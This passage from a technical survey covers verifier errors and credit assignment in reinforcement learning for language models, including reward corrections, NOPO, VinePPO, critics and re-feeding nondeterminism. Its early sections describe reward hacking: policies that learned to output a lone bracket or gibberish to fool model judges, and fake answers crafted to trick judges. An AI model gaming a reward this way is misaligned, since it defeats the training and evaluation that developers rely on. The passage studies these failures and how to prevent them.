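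Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second judge to make it more accurate. On answers that the rule checker hadn't accepted, the judge's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. In training, though, it did worse than the original judge. The best policy trained with it averaged 55.6%, barely above the result with the rule checker alone.

After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge suddenly rose, while true performance, as measured by the stronger model GPT-4o, was falling. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with a long string of meaningless text. Accuracy on the benchmarks then collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against other model judges have also collapsed onto empty or formulaic outputs.

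Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of fake answer on a range of judges. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases against their judge from 21.7% to 35%. The original judge also accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols, but the policy trained with it never exploited this. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this weakness, so the original judge might fail with a stronger policy.

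Larger judges were usually harder to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the fake answers of each main type, but a math-specialized version of the same size accepted up to 37.8%. The most robust judge, xVerify, has only 3 billion parameters and accepted at most 1.1%. In a full training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy did not collapse. xVerify gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a fake answer more chance to influence the verdict. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the judges also differ in their training.

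### Training on leaky tests

False positives don't always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps, and had fixed the main hypotheses and their analysis before the experiment.

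The copy trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On unseen tasks, scored with the larger test sets, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The extra reward was therefore a measurement error that had almost no effect on what the model learned.

Some of the reward went to incorrect programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test sets and judged 48% to be truly wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share judged wrong was 45% and 63% in two other model families.

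The policy did not learn to produce more of these programs. Their share of the rewarded rollouts was as high in the first steps as later, and it did not grow when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the affected tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so there was no sign that the policy had learned a trick.

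The results may differ from the bracket case because the bracket error can be reused more widely. A judge that accepts a bracket may accept it on any problem, so a model can earn reward on all of them by outputting one. The wrong Python programs were real attempts at their tasks, and each passed only because of a gap in that task's tests. GRPO also gives a wrongly accepted program the same advantage as a correct one in the same group, so it doesn't favor the wrong one. The danger comes from groups where every accepted program is wrong, which made up 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

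The models were small, the tasks short and the runs brief, so a larger policy might still learn to exploit such gaps. Training on weak tests may also have hurt performance on unseen tasks with leaky tests, where the model trained that way ended 1.6 points behind the other one. But the difference depended on a few tasks and did not clearly recur in the other two families.

It takes little compute to find most of the test suites that accept wrong programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted which tasks would later reward false positives (rank correlation 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

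### Error rates change with the policy

A false-positive rate is an average over a particular set of wrong answers. Developers usually measure it on answers from an untrained or different model, but the policy's mistakes change during training.

Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the empty symbols, but such answers hardly occur in an ordinary test set, so they barely affect the measured error rate. A policy can still exploit them during training. Suppose the judge rejects the policy's ordinary mistakes. On a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time, real attempts earn an average reward of 0.20 and empty symbols about 0.30, whereas on a problem that it solves half of the time, real attempts earn more. Training therefore favors empty symbols most on the hardest problems, provided that the policy tries them often enough for the reward to affect it.

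Even without such tricks, a verifier's error rates can change as the policy improves. The rule checkers in Huang and colleagues' tests rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that judges solutions without an answer key. It caught 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. They note that these comparisons used fixed sets of answers, and that nobody has yet tracked the change during a training run.

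A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is still somewhat useful for predicting whether it will improve a policy. In one surveyed study, judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved the policy, while judges that were right 81% of the time or less made it worse than before training. Small differences in accuracy are less informative, and even a large difference can have little effect on the trained policy. xVerify was a far more accurate classifier than a standard rule checker, but it improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

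A developer can also train a judge to reject known tricks. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, this prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search found other tokens that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and testing model judges with deliberately deceptive answers.

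### Correcting the reward with known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, simple algebra can undo their effect on the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call one method the backward correction. It replaces the verifier's verdict $r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-f_+}{J}$$

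Suppose the false-positive rate $f_+$ is 10% and the false-negative rate $f_-$ is 20%, so J is 0.7. An accepted rollout now gets 0.9/0.7, or +1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct rollout 80% of the time, so its average reward is

$$0.8\times1.286+0.2\times(-0.143)=1$$

A wrong rollout gets +1.29 in 10% of cases and −0.14 in the other 90%, which averages to zero, the reward a perfect verifier would give.

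The corrected rewards are right only on average. The reward of a single correct rollout now varies from one verdict to the next, with a variance of $f_-(1-f_-)/J^2$, which grows rapidly as $J$ shrinks. The table gives the corrected rewards at four noise levels, along with the results of El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K at these levels with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With clean rewards, the model reached 74.3%.

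| False-positive and false-negative rate | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Variance for a correct rollout | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | +1.29 | −0.14 | 0.33 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | +1.60 | −0.40 | 0.84 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | +2.33 | −1.00 | 2.67 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | +6.00 | −4.00 | 25 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

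Estimating a correct rollout's average reward to within 0.1 (one standard error) takes about 33 verdicts when J is 0.7 and 2,500 when J is 0.1. In the experiments, the correction recovered 31% to 55% of the accuracy lost to noise.

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant $f_+/J$ and leaves the uncorrected advantage divided by $J$. So if a developer uses one pair of error rates for all prompts, as El Mansouri and colleagues did, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number. This restores the balance between the reward and the KL penalty that the noise had upset, but it adds no information about which rollouts were correct. A developer could get the same effect by weakening the penalty and raising the learning rate.

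Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels a factor of 1/J, so the correction has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore correct the rewards first, subtract the group mean, and divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier would have produced. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards.

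In a group of eight rollouts with three acceptances and the same error rates of 10% and 20%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.547 (dividing by seven, as the method requires). Verifier errors account for about 0.240 of this, which leaves 0.307, or a standard deviation of 0.554. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation raises the advantage of an accepted rollout from +1.21 to +1.61 and lowers that of a rejected one from −0.72 to −0.97. In small groups the estimate of the remaining variance can be negative, in which case the method substitutes a small positive number.

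### The forward correction

The backward correction needs both error rates, and the false-positive rate is hard to measure because someone has to find the wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $f_-$. In the policy gradient, it gives accepted rollouts a weight of $+f_-$ and rejected ones a weight of $-(1-f_-)$.

With a false-negative rate of 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The verifier accepts a correct rollout 80% of the time, so its average weight is

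$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times(-0.8)=0$$

If the false-positive rate is 10%, a wrong rollout has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8, or −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update leaves correct rollouts alone and discourages wrong ones. The average update has the same direction as with a perfect verifier, because adding the same amount to every rollout's weight doesn't change it. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the update, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

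Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule checker's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. Rechecking during training also keeps the estimate up to date as the policy changes. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction led to faster learning than the backward one and was more stable under heavy noise.

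### Gains and failures with real errors

The corrections produce their largest gains when the noise is artificial. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues added false negatives that depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised their policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward.

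El Mansouri and colleagues used existing reward models as verifiers and estimated their error rates from about 1,500 labeled examples. Correcting for these errors raised scores on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On code, where the reward model accepted more than half of the wrong programs, the correction raised scores by 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

One of their comparisons is a reason for caution about the smaller gains. With ordinary GRPO, they tried correcting the rewards without changing the divisor, which by their algebra should have no effect. Accuracy nevertheless dropped from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Chance or some detail of the software must explain the drop, though they take it as confirmation that the method needs both parts. The full method gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same comparison,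 less than this 3.7-point drop. Gupta and Joshi add that the experiments left out clipping, and that adding it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

Both corrections assume that errors are random, which isn't true of errors caused by wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on the flawed database questions in BIRD. It gave no consistent improvement over plain GRPO and did significantly worse with one model. Accuracy was 5.1% to 16.3% lower than with training on the corrected questions.

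The backward correction shows the reason most clearly. Suppose that half the answer keys are wrong. J is 1 on the prompts with correct keys, which need no correction, and zero or negative on the others, where the updates are useless or harmful. With an overall J of 0.5, the correction would double the updates on both kinds of prompt, including those that teach the wrong answer. Telling the two kinds apart requires checking the keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested either correction on false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

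### Learning only from rejections

Another way to handle false positives is not to reinforce accepted rollouts. Unit tests and constraint checks can have many false positives but few or no false negatives, so their rejections are reliable. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the method of Xu, He and colleagues, makes rejected rollouts less likely and treats accepted ones as unlabeled.

On its own, pushing against rejected rollouts would teach the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead. NOPO limits this push in two ways. The push fades once the policy has made a rejected rollout clearly less likely than the starting model did. NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group that the verifier accepted, so with two acceptances out of eight it has a quarter of its full strength, and with none the group has no effect.

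Xu, He and colleagues measured the share of problems that a policy solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks in code, logic and math, this share was 46.9% for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. NOPO's advantage was small or absent on the olympiad problems, where the model judged itself and rejected little.

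This measure favors a policy that keeps trying varied approaches, and it doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. NOPO also can't discourage an error that the verifier accepts. When it lowers the probability of rejected rollouts, some of that probability moves to wrong rollouts that pass the tests.

### Single steps after a correction

All these methods change the score of a whole rollout and give every step in it the same credit. In the group of eight with three acceptances, every step of a wrongly accepted rollout gets +1.21 before the correction and +1.61 afterwards, including the step that caused the failure. The correction makes the reward right on average over many rollouts, but it doesn't identify that step or show which acceptance was false.

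Dividing the rewards by J also doesn't make two steps easier to compare. In the earlier comparison between steps with success rates of 60% and 40%, randomly flipping 20% of the rewards raised the number of continuations needed per step from 48 to 137. Dividing by J restores the original gap between the two steps, but it enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the comparison still takes 137 continuations per step.

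Correcting the verifier's errors reduces the number of continuations needed. If a verifier rejects 20% of correct results and accepts no wrong ones, the same comparison takes 73 continuations per step. If a second judge accepted every correct result the verifier had rejected, and added no errors of its own, the comparison would take 48.

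## Estimating a step's worth from sampled continuations or a critic

Correcting a verifier's errors makes a whole rollout's score more accurate, but doesn't show which steps contributed to it. Crediting a step requires estimating the policy's chance of success before and after it. This can be done by sampling continuations from each point and counting how many succeed, or by training a critic to predict the chance.

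### Restarting from a partial rollout

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, which they first released in 2024, brought sampled continuations into the training of language models. Their method keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic's predictions. It cuts a rollout into steps, and at each cut the policy writes $K$ continuations to the end of the task. Their average reward, $\hat V$, estimates the chance of success at that point. Every token in step $i$ then gets the advantage

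$$\hat A_i=\hat V(s_{i+1})-\hat V(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the text before the step. After the last step, the rollout's own reward takes the place of the estimate. Restarting is easy when the policy only writes text, because the text so far contains everything about the state of the task. For an agent that has edited files or sent messages, someone would also have to restore its surroundings.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critics were poor at predicting success on reasoning tasks and barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Sampled continuations give the right success rate on average because they come from the policy itself. VinePPO, which uses these continuations instead of a critic, trained better policies than PPO in less time on two sets of math problems.

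The advantages of all the steps add up to the final reward minus the estimate at the start, because the intermediate estimates cancel. VinePPO divides this amount among the steps, whereas uniform credit with the starting estimate as the baseline would give the full amount to every step. If chance makes an intermediate estimate too high, the step before it gets too much credit and the step after it loses the same amount.

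Such errors are large when $K$ is small. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), which also used VinePPO, set $K$ to 3. At a success rate of 50%, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 41 percentage points. Under uniform credit, every step receives the reward minus the expected reward, which has a standard deviation of 50 points, so three continuations per cut reduce the noise in a step's credit only modestly. Nine continuations per cut would reduce it to 24 points.

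If one step leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, sampling three continuations from each will rank the better step higher in 54% of comparisons, tie the two in 28%, and rank the worse step higher in 18%. Du and colleagues found from their measurements that most real steps matter much less than that.

The method also requires generating a lot of extra text. A rollout of 20 equal steps with three continuations per cut needs 60 continuations. They average about half the rollout's length, so together they contain as much text as about 30 full rollouts.

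Later methods try to use fewer continuations or reuse them. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to segments, which are longer than tokens but shorter than whole rollouts, so it estimates values at fewer points than a token-level method would. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) uses rollouts that share a beginning and then branch. It averages the results below each branch to estimate the value at that point, and all the branches can also be used for training.

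### Predicting success with a critic

A critic needs no extra continuations because it learns from earlier rollouts. However, its errors can be systematic. If it hasn't learned that a certain kind of step helps, it will undervalue that kind of step in every rollout.

PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how far it relies on the critic. Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction before step $t$. When the reward comes only at the end, the change in prediction across a step is

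$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \delta_T=R-V(s_T)$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $T$ is the last step. The step's advantage is this change plus the later ones, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the critic's prediction after the step minus its prediction before it. This is VinePPO's formula with predicted success rates instead of sampled ones. Using a prediction about a later point in place of the real outcome is called bootstrapping. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the real reward minus the prediction before the step.

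The table shows a successful rollout of four steps. Step 2 resembles the successful check in Du and colleagues' geometry example. The critic's predictions are correct. The last column shows uniform credit, which is the reward minus the initial 50% chance of success.

| Step | Chance of success before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 52% | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
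| 2 | 52% → 94% | +0.42 | +0.44 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 94% → 95% | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 95% → success | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.50 |

Only full bootstrapping singles out step 2, and it works only if the critic is right. A critic that kept predicting 52% until the end would give step 2 no credit and the last step +0.48. At $\lambda=1$, step 1 gets as much credit as step 2 because it also came before the success. Step 1's credit is still right on average, since nearly half of the rollouts with the same first step fail and give it negative credit. But it takes many rollouts to see that step 1 hardly matters.

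Reinforcement learning methods for language models rarely bootstrap. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, found that nearly all of them rely on the results of complete rollouts instead, although bootstrapping is well established elsewhere in reinforcement learning. One exception is *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026), which, according to Wei and colleagues, bootstraps only at the boundaries between segments.

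### When a critic improves training

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the number of rollouts per update (the batch size) and how heavily PPO bootstraps, which $\lambda$ controls. A fixed $\lambda$ would give the real reward almost no weight at the early tokens of a long response, so they adjusted $\lambda$ to the response's length. The real reward's weight at the first token was 0.005%, 14% or 51%, depending on the version.

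They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems and a 4-billion-parameter agent on tasks solved by typing commands into a terminal. The table shows average test scores in percent. The percentages in the column headings are the weights of the real reward at the first token.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, 0.005% | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
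| Math | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped when batches were small. With large batches, GRPO matched the two versions that bootstrap lightly and outperformed the one that relies almost entirely on the critic. GRPO needed a batch size of 2,048 to catch up on the terminal tasks, compared with 256 or 1,024 in math.

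The simulated control tasks isolate the effect of length, which is only one of the differences between math and terminal tasks. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when a rollout had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. In the longest runs with the simulated robot, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size.

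Wei and colleagues explain this pattern by how closely an update points in the ideal direction. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between the two as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $\nu$ is the noise scale from the earlier discussion of long rollouts. The alignment $c$ is the similarity that would remain with an infinitely large batch. A biased critic lowers $c$, and adding more rollouts cannot raise it.

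Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO has 0.8 and 1,000. With 512 rollouts, the similarity is 0.34 for GRPO and 0.47 for PPO. With 65,536 rollouts, it is 0.97 for GRPO and 0.79 for PPO. The two similarities are equal at about 4,300 rollouts. If rollouts became ten times longer and both noise scales grew tenfold, they would be equal at about 43,000.

Measurements on the simulated robot support the explanation. At fixed points in training, Wei and colleagues estimated the ideal direction from about two million rollouts. PPO's alignment with that direction was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavily bootstrapped PPO lost more alignment as training went on.

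A critic also takes computing time. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of initial critic training, which all the PPO runs shared. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO's score with 18% to 29% less computing time.

The terminal results come from one training run per setting. PPO attempted each task once per batch and GRPO attempted each 16 times, so a batch of 128 attempts covered 128 tasks for PPO but only eight for GRPO. PPO's greater variety of tasks may explain part of its lead. In math and the robot task, a different group size would hardly have improved GRPO's direction, but Wei and colleagues did not check this for the terminal agent.

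These gains also don't show that the critics found the decisive steps. In the control tasks, PPO without any bootstrapping scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the most lightly bootstrapped version, so a good baseline at each step was evidently enough. A better critic also didn't necessarily produce a better policy. In math, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for one without it, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems.

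This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Kazemnejad and colleagues. A critic that ranks steps badly can still reduce noise when PPO uses it mainly as a baseline, but it does more harm when its predictions replace the real outcome.

### Token weights without a critic

Two other methods give tokens in the same rollout different weights without using a critic or extra continuations. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) starts from the eligibility trace, an equivalent way of writing PPO's sum. The trace passes each change in prediction back to the earlier tokens, with weights that shrink with distance, instead of collecting the later changes for each token. Without a critic there are no changes in prediction, so *GRPO-λ* uses GRPO's advantage in their place.

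GRPO's advantage $A$ is the same for every token, which has an important consequence. Adding up everything that reaches a token with $n$ tokens left in the rollout, counting itself, gives

$$A\,(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{n-1})=A\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}$$

before clipping. At $\lambda=0.99$, the last token has a weight of 1, a token 69 places from the end has a weight of 50, and tokens far from the end have almost 100. The weight depends only on a token's position, not on whether it helped.

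Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on several sets of math problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The average score rose from 33.4% to 34.6% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 33.5% to 36.3% for another, from 14.2% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.9% to 45.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They highlight a gain of more than 4 points for the largest model, but that comes from one of the training sets.

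Better credit assignment probably doesn't explain these gains. One variant of the method uses nearly the opposite weighting, rising from 1 at the first token to almost 100 later on, and performed about as well on average. The gains may depend more on the larger updates than on which tokens receive them.

Parthasarathi and colleagues say that the gains came with less stable training. The policy moved further from the starting model than it did with GRPO. They limited negative advantages to −0.1 to keep training stable, but the policy then moved much further still. When they rewarded both the format and the correctness of answers, the policy sometimes learned to optimize the easier reward. They prevented this by teaching the format beforehand and rewarding only correct answers.

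Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, aim directly at the noise in the update. GRPO subtracts a plain average of the group's rewards. They instead give more weight to rollouts that have already contributed a lot of noise. At position $t$, the baseline is

$$B_t=\frac{\sum_i R_i W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $W_{i,t}$ is the total squared size of its gradient terms up to that position. Computing these sizes exactly would be very expensive, so they estimate each one from the probabilities that the model has already calculated. Near-certain tokens again add practically nothing.

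Suppose one of four rollouts succeeds. If all four have accumulated the same amount of noise, the baseline is 0.25 and the success has an advantage of +0.75. If the success has accumulated three times as much noise as each failure, the baseline rises to 0.5 and its advantage falls to +0.5. The noisiest rollouts therefore get smaller advantages, which steadies the update. The advantage also changes along the rollout because the noise builds up at different rates.

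Li and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved math problems in a single response and a 7-billion-parameter model that could also run Python code over several turns. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% with the method and 57.0% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% with the method, 45.6% with GRPO, and 54.5% with SimpleTIR, an existing method that improves stability by discarding invalid rollouts.

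These are each run's best scores, so they don't show what happened afterwards. In the single-response runs, the compared methods learned for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and accuracy collapsed. The runs with the new baseline remained stable, including code runs with responses of up to 16,000 tokens or up to ten turns. A group of four rollouts also performed about as well as a group of 32, while using 66% fewer tokens in the single-response runs and 68% fewer in the code runs.

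This is good evidence that noisy updates can cause a collapse even when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier, but it doesn't show that the method identifies useful steps. As in GRPO, no token in a successful rollout can have a negative advantage when rewards are pass-or-fail. The same is true of GRPO-λ, whose weights are all positive. So neither method can discourage a harmful step in a successful rollout, whereas VinePPO and a bootstrapped critic can.

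### Replaying the same point twice

Methods that restart from a partial rollout assume they can return the model to exactly the state it was in. They usually do this by re-feeding the earlier text to the model as a new prompt. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) tested how much re-feeding affects estimates of step credit.

While a model writes, the software that runs it stores intermediate results for every token. Re-feeding the text makes the software calculate these results again, often in larger chunks and alongside other requests, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round as they add, a different order can change the last digits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the continuation may then differ.

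Matteson used school math problems from GSM8K and examined tokens where the model's top two choices had fairly similar probabilities. For each token, the model generated several continuations after the original token and the same number after the best alternative. The difference in success rate between the two sets is the token's estimated credit.

Matteson then made each estimate three times. The first pass resumed from the stored intermediate results. The second repeated the same requests to measure how much the estimates vary without re-feeding. The third cleared the stored results and re-fed the text. All three used the same random seeds, so with exact arithmetic their estimates would have been identical.

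The table shows how often the sign of an estimate (positive, negative or zero) differed from its sign in the first pass, counting only estimates that were nonzero in at least one pass. The last two columns give the overlap between two sets of tokens, those with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in the first pass and those with one in the later pass. The overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

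| Model and number of continuations | Sign differs, identical repeat | Sign differs, re-fed text | Overlap, identical repeat | Overlap, re-fed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 (always the likeliest token) | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
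| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4, batch-invariant software | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even identical repeats disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, and re-feeding the text added another 14 to 28 percentage points. In most of these cases, one estimate was zero and the other wasn't. Estimates switched between positive and negative in 0.5% to 6.2% of cases with re-fed text and in up to 5.9% with identical repeats.

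The last row shows that the estimates differed between passes because the order in which the computer added numbers depended on what else it was processing. With batch-invariant software, which keeps that order fixed, all 395 estimates were identical in the three passes, as were the other outputs Matteson recorded. This check covered one model and ten problems.

Re-feeding did not consistently push the estimates up or down. In the main experiment, the average shift was −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to +0.006. Re-feeding should therefore do little harm to training that averages over many tokens and rollouts, and the result doesn't overturn VinePPO's findings.

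The percentages apply to undecided tokens in one set of easy problems, run with one version of one program. If only estimates that were nonzero in the first pass are counted, re-feeding adds 7 to 21 points instead of 14 to 28. Matteson never compared two re-fed passes, so how much they vary is unknown. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's exact state. Such findings could make that tool more attractive, but Matteson recommends another group's batch-invariant software as the first choice.

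### Why noise that averages out can spoil selection

Some researchers use step credit to identify critical tokens, either to study them or to train only on them. They typically keep every token whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. This selection depends on the individual estimates, which can all be poor even when their average is accurate.

Suppose that, of 1,000 tokens on problems the policy solves half of the time, 20 are decisive, with effects so large that any measurement detects them, and the other 980 have no effect. With four continuations per option, the estimated effect of each of the 980 tokens has a standard error of 0.35, but the average of those estimates would still be accurate to about 0.01.

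If we select every token with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, 29% of the tokens without effect, or about 283, will pass by chance. With the 20 decisive tokens, that makes about 303 selected tokens, of which 93% don't matter. Repeating the measurement with new continuations would select the same 20 and a largely different set of false ones. With 16 continuations per option, only about seven tokens without effect would pass.

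Selection also exaggerates effects. Each of the 283 false tokens has an estimated effect of at least 0.5, although its true effect is zero. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average over all tokens, but selection keeps the large errors and discards the small ones.

This fits Matteson's measurements. Whenever the first pass and a later one disagreed about selecting a token, at least one estimate was so close to the threshold that a different result from a single continuation could have changed the selection. The overlap with re-fed text also rose from 0.68 with four continuations to 0.90 with 16.

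Batch-invariant software makes an estimate repeatable but not more accurate. A rerun with the same random seeds selects the same tokens, including the 283 false positives. Separating the false positives from the decisive tokens requires more continuations or a repeat with new seeds.

### Verifier errors and step credit together

All these comparisons used verifiers without added errors. No one appears to have published an experiment that adds verifier errors at known rates and compares methods of assigning credit to steps. Gupta and Joshi's overview of how verifier errors affect training lists none. Rad and colleagues used GRPO at every noise level. Zhu and Kang compared algorithms on wrong labels, but those algorithms differ in clipping, sampling and reward correction, not in how they divide credit between steps.

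Lv and colleagues trained models with randomly flipped rewards, using PPO according to Gupta and Joshi. Qwen2.5-7B lost little accuracy even with 40% of rewards flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4. So a critic doesn't reliably protect training from random errors, but without matching GRPO runs the experiment can't show whether it helps.

*VRPO* (2025) comes closest to the missing trial. It argues that noisy rewards distort PPO's advantages, giving important tokens too little weight, and that a stronger critic can compensate. Its critic uses signals from a separate language model and filters out irrelevant information. The paper reports more stable training and better final policies than with methods that only clean up the reward.

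The formulas above suggest what such a trial might find. If the verifier wrongly rejects the final answer of the successful four-step rollout from earlier, the critic's predictions stay the same, because it learned them from many earlier verdicts.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.11 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +0.42 | +0.19 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.94 | −0.50 |
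| 4 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.50 |

When the verifier wrongly rejects a rollout, uniform credit discourages the decisive step along with all the others. With full bootstrapping or VinePPO, that error affects only the last step's credit. VinePPO's verifier must also judge all the continuations, but one wrong verdict there changes one estimate by $1/K$ and affects only the two steps on either side of the point where that continuation starts. Random errors should therefore distort the credit of earlier steps less than they do under uniform credit, provided that the estimates are good.

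Verifier errors that the policy can trigger could become more dangerous. Suppose the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, and the verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word. If continuations rarely contain the word by chance, they earn an average reward of 0.25 before the policy writes it. Once the policy has written it, every continuation earns 1. The step with the word therefore gets +0.75 credit, and every later step gets zero, whether its reasoning is right or wrong.

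Egashira and colleagues found that models trained with uniform credit adopted a whole style of answer along with such a word. Accurate step credit would reinforce the word directly, so a policy might learn the trick faster.

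## Using a model to mark the steps

A language model can read a rollout and mark which steps were good, which takes less compute than sampling continuations. But the marks usually reflect whether a step is correct, not how much it changed the chance of success. Some marks are also wrong, and when they become part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the errors.

### Replacing the first error

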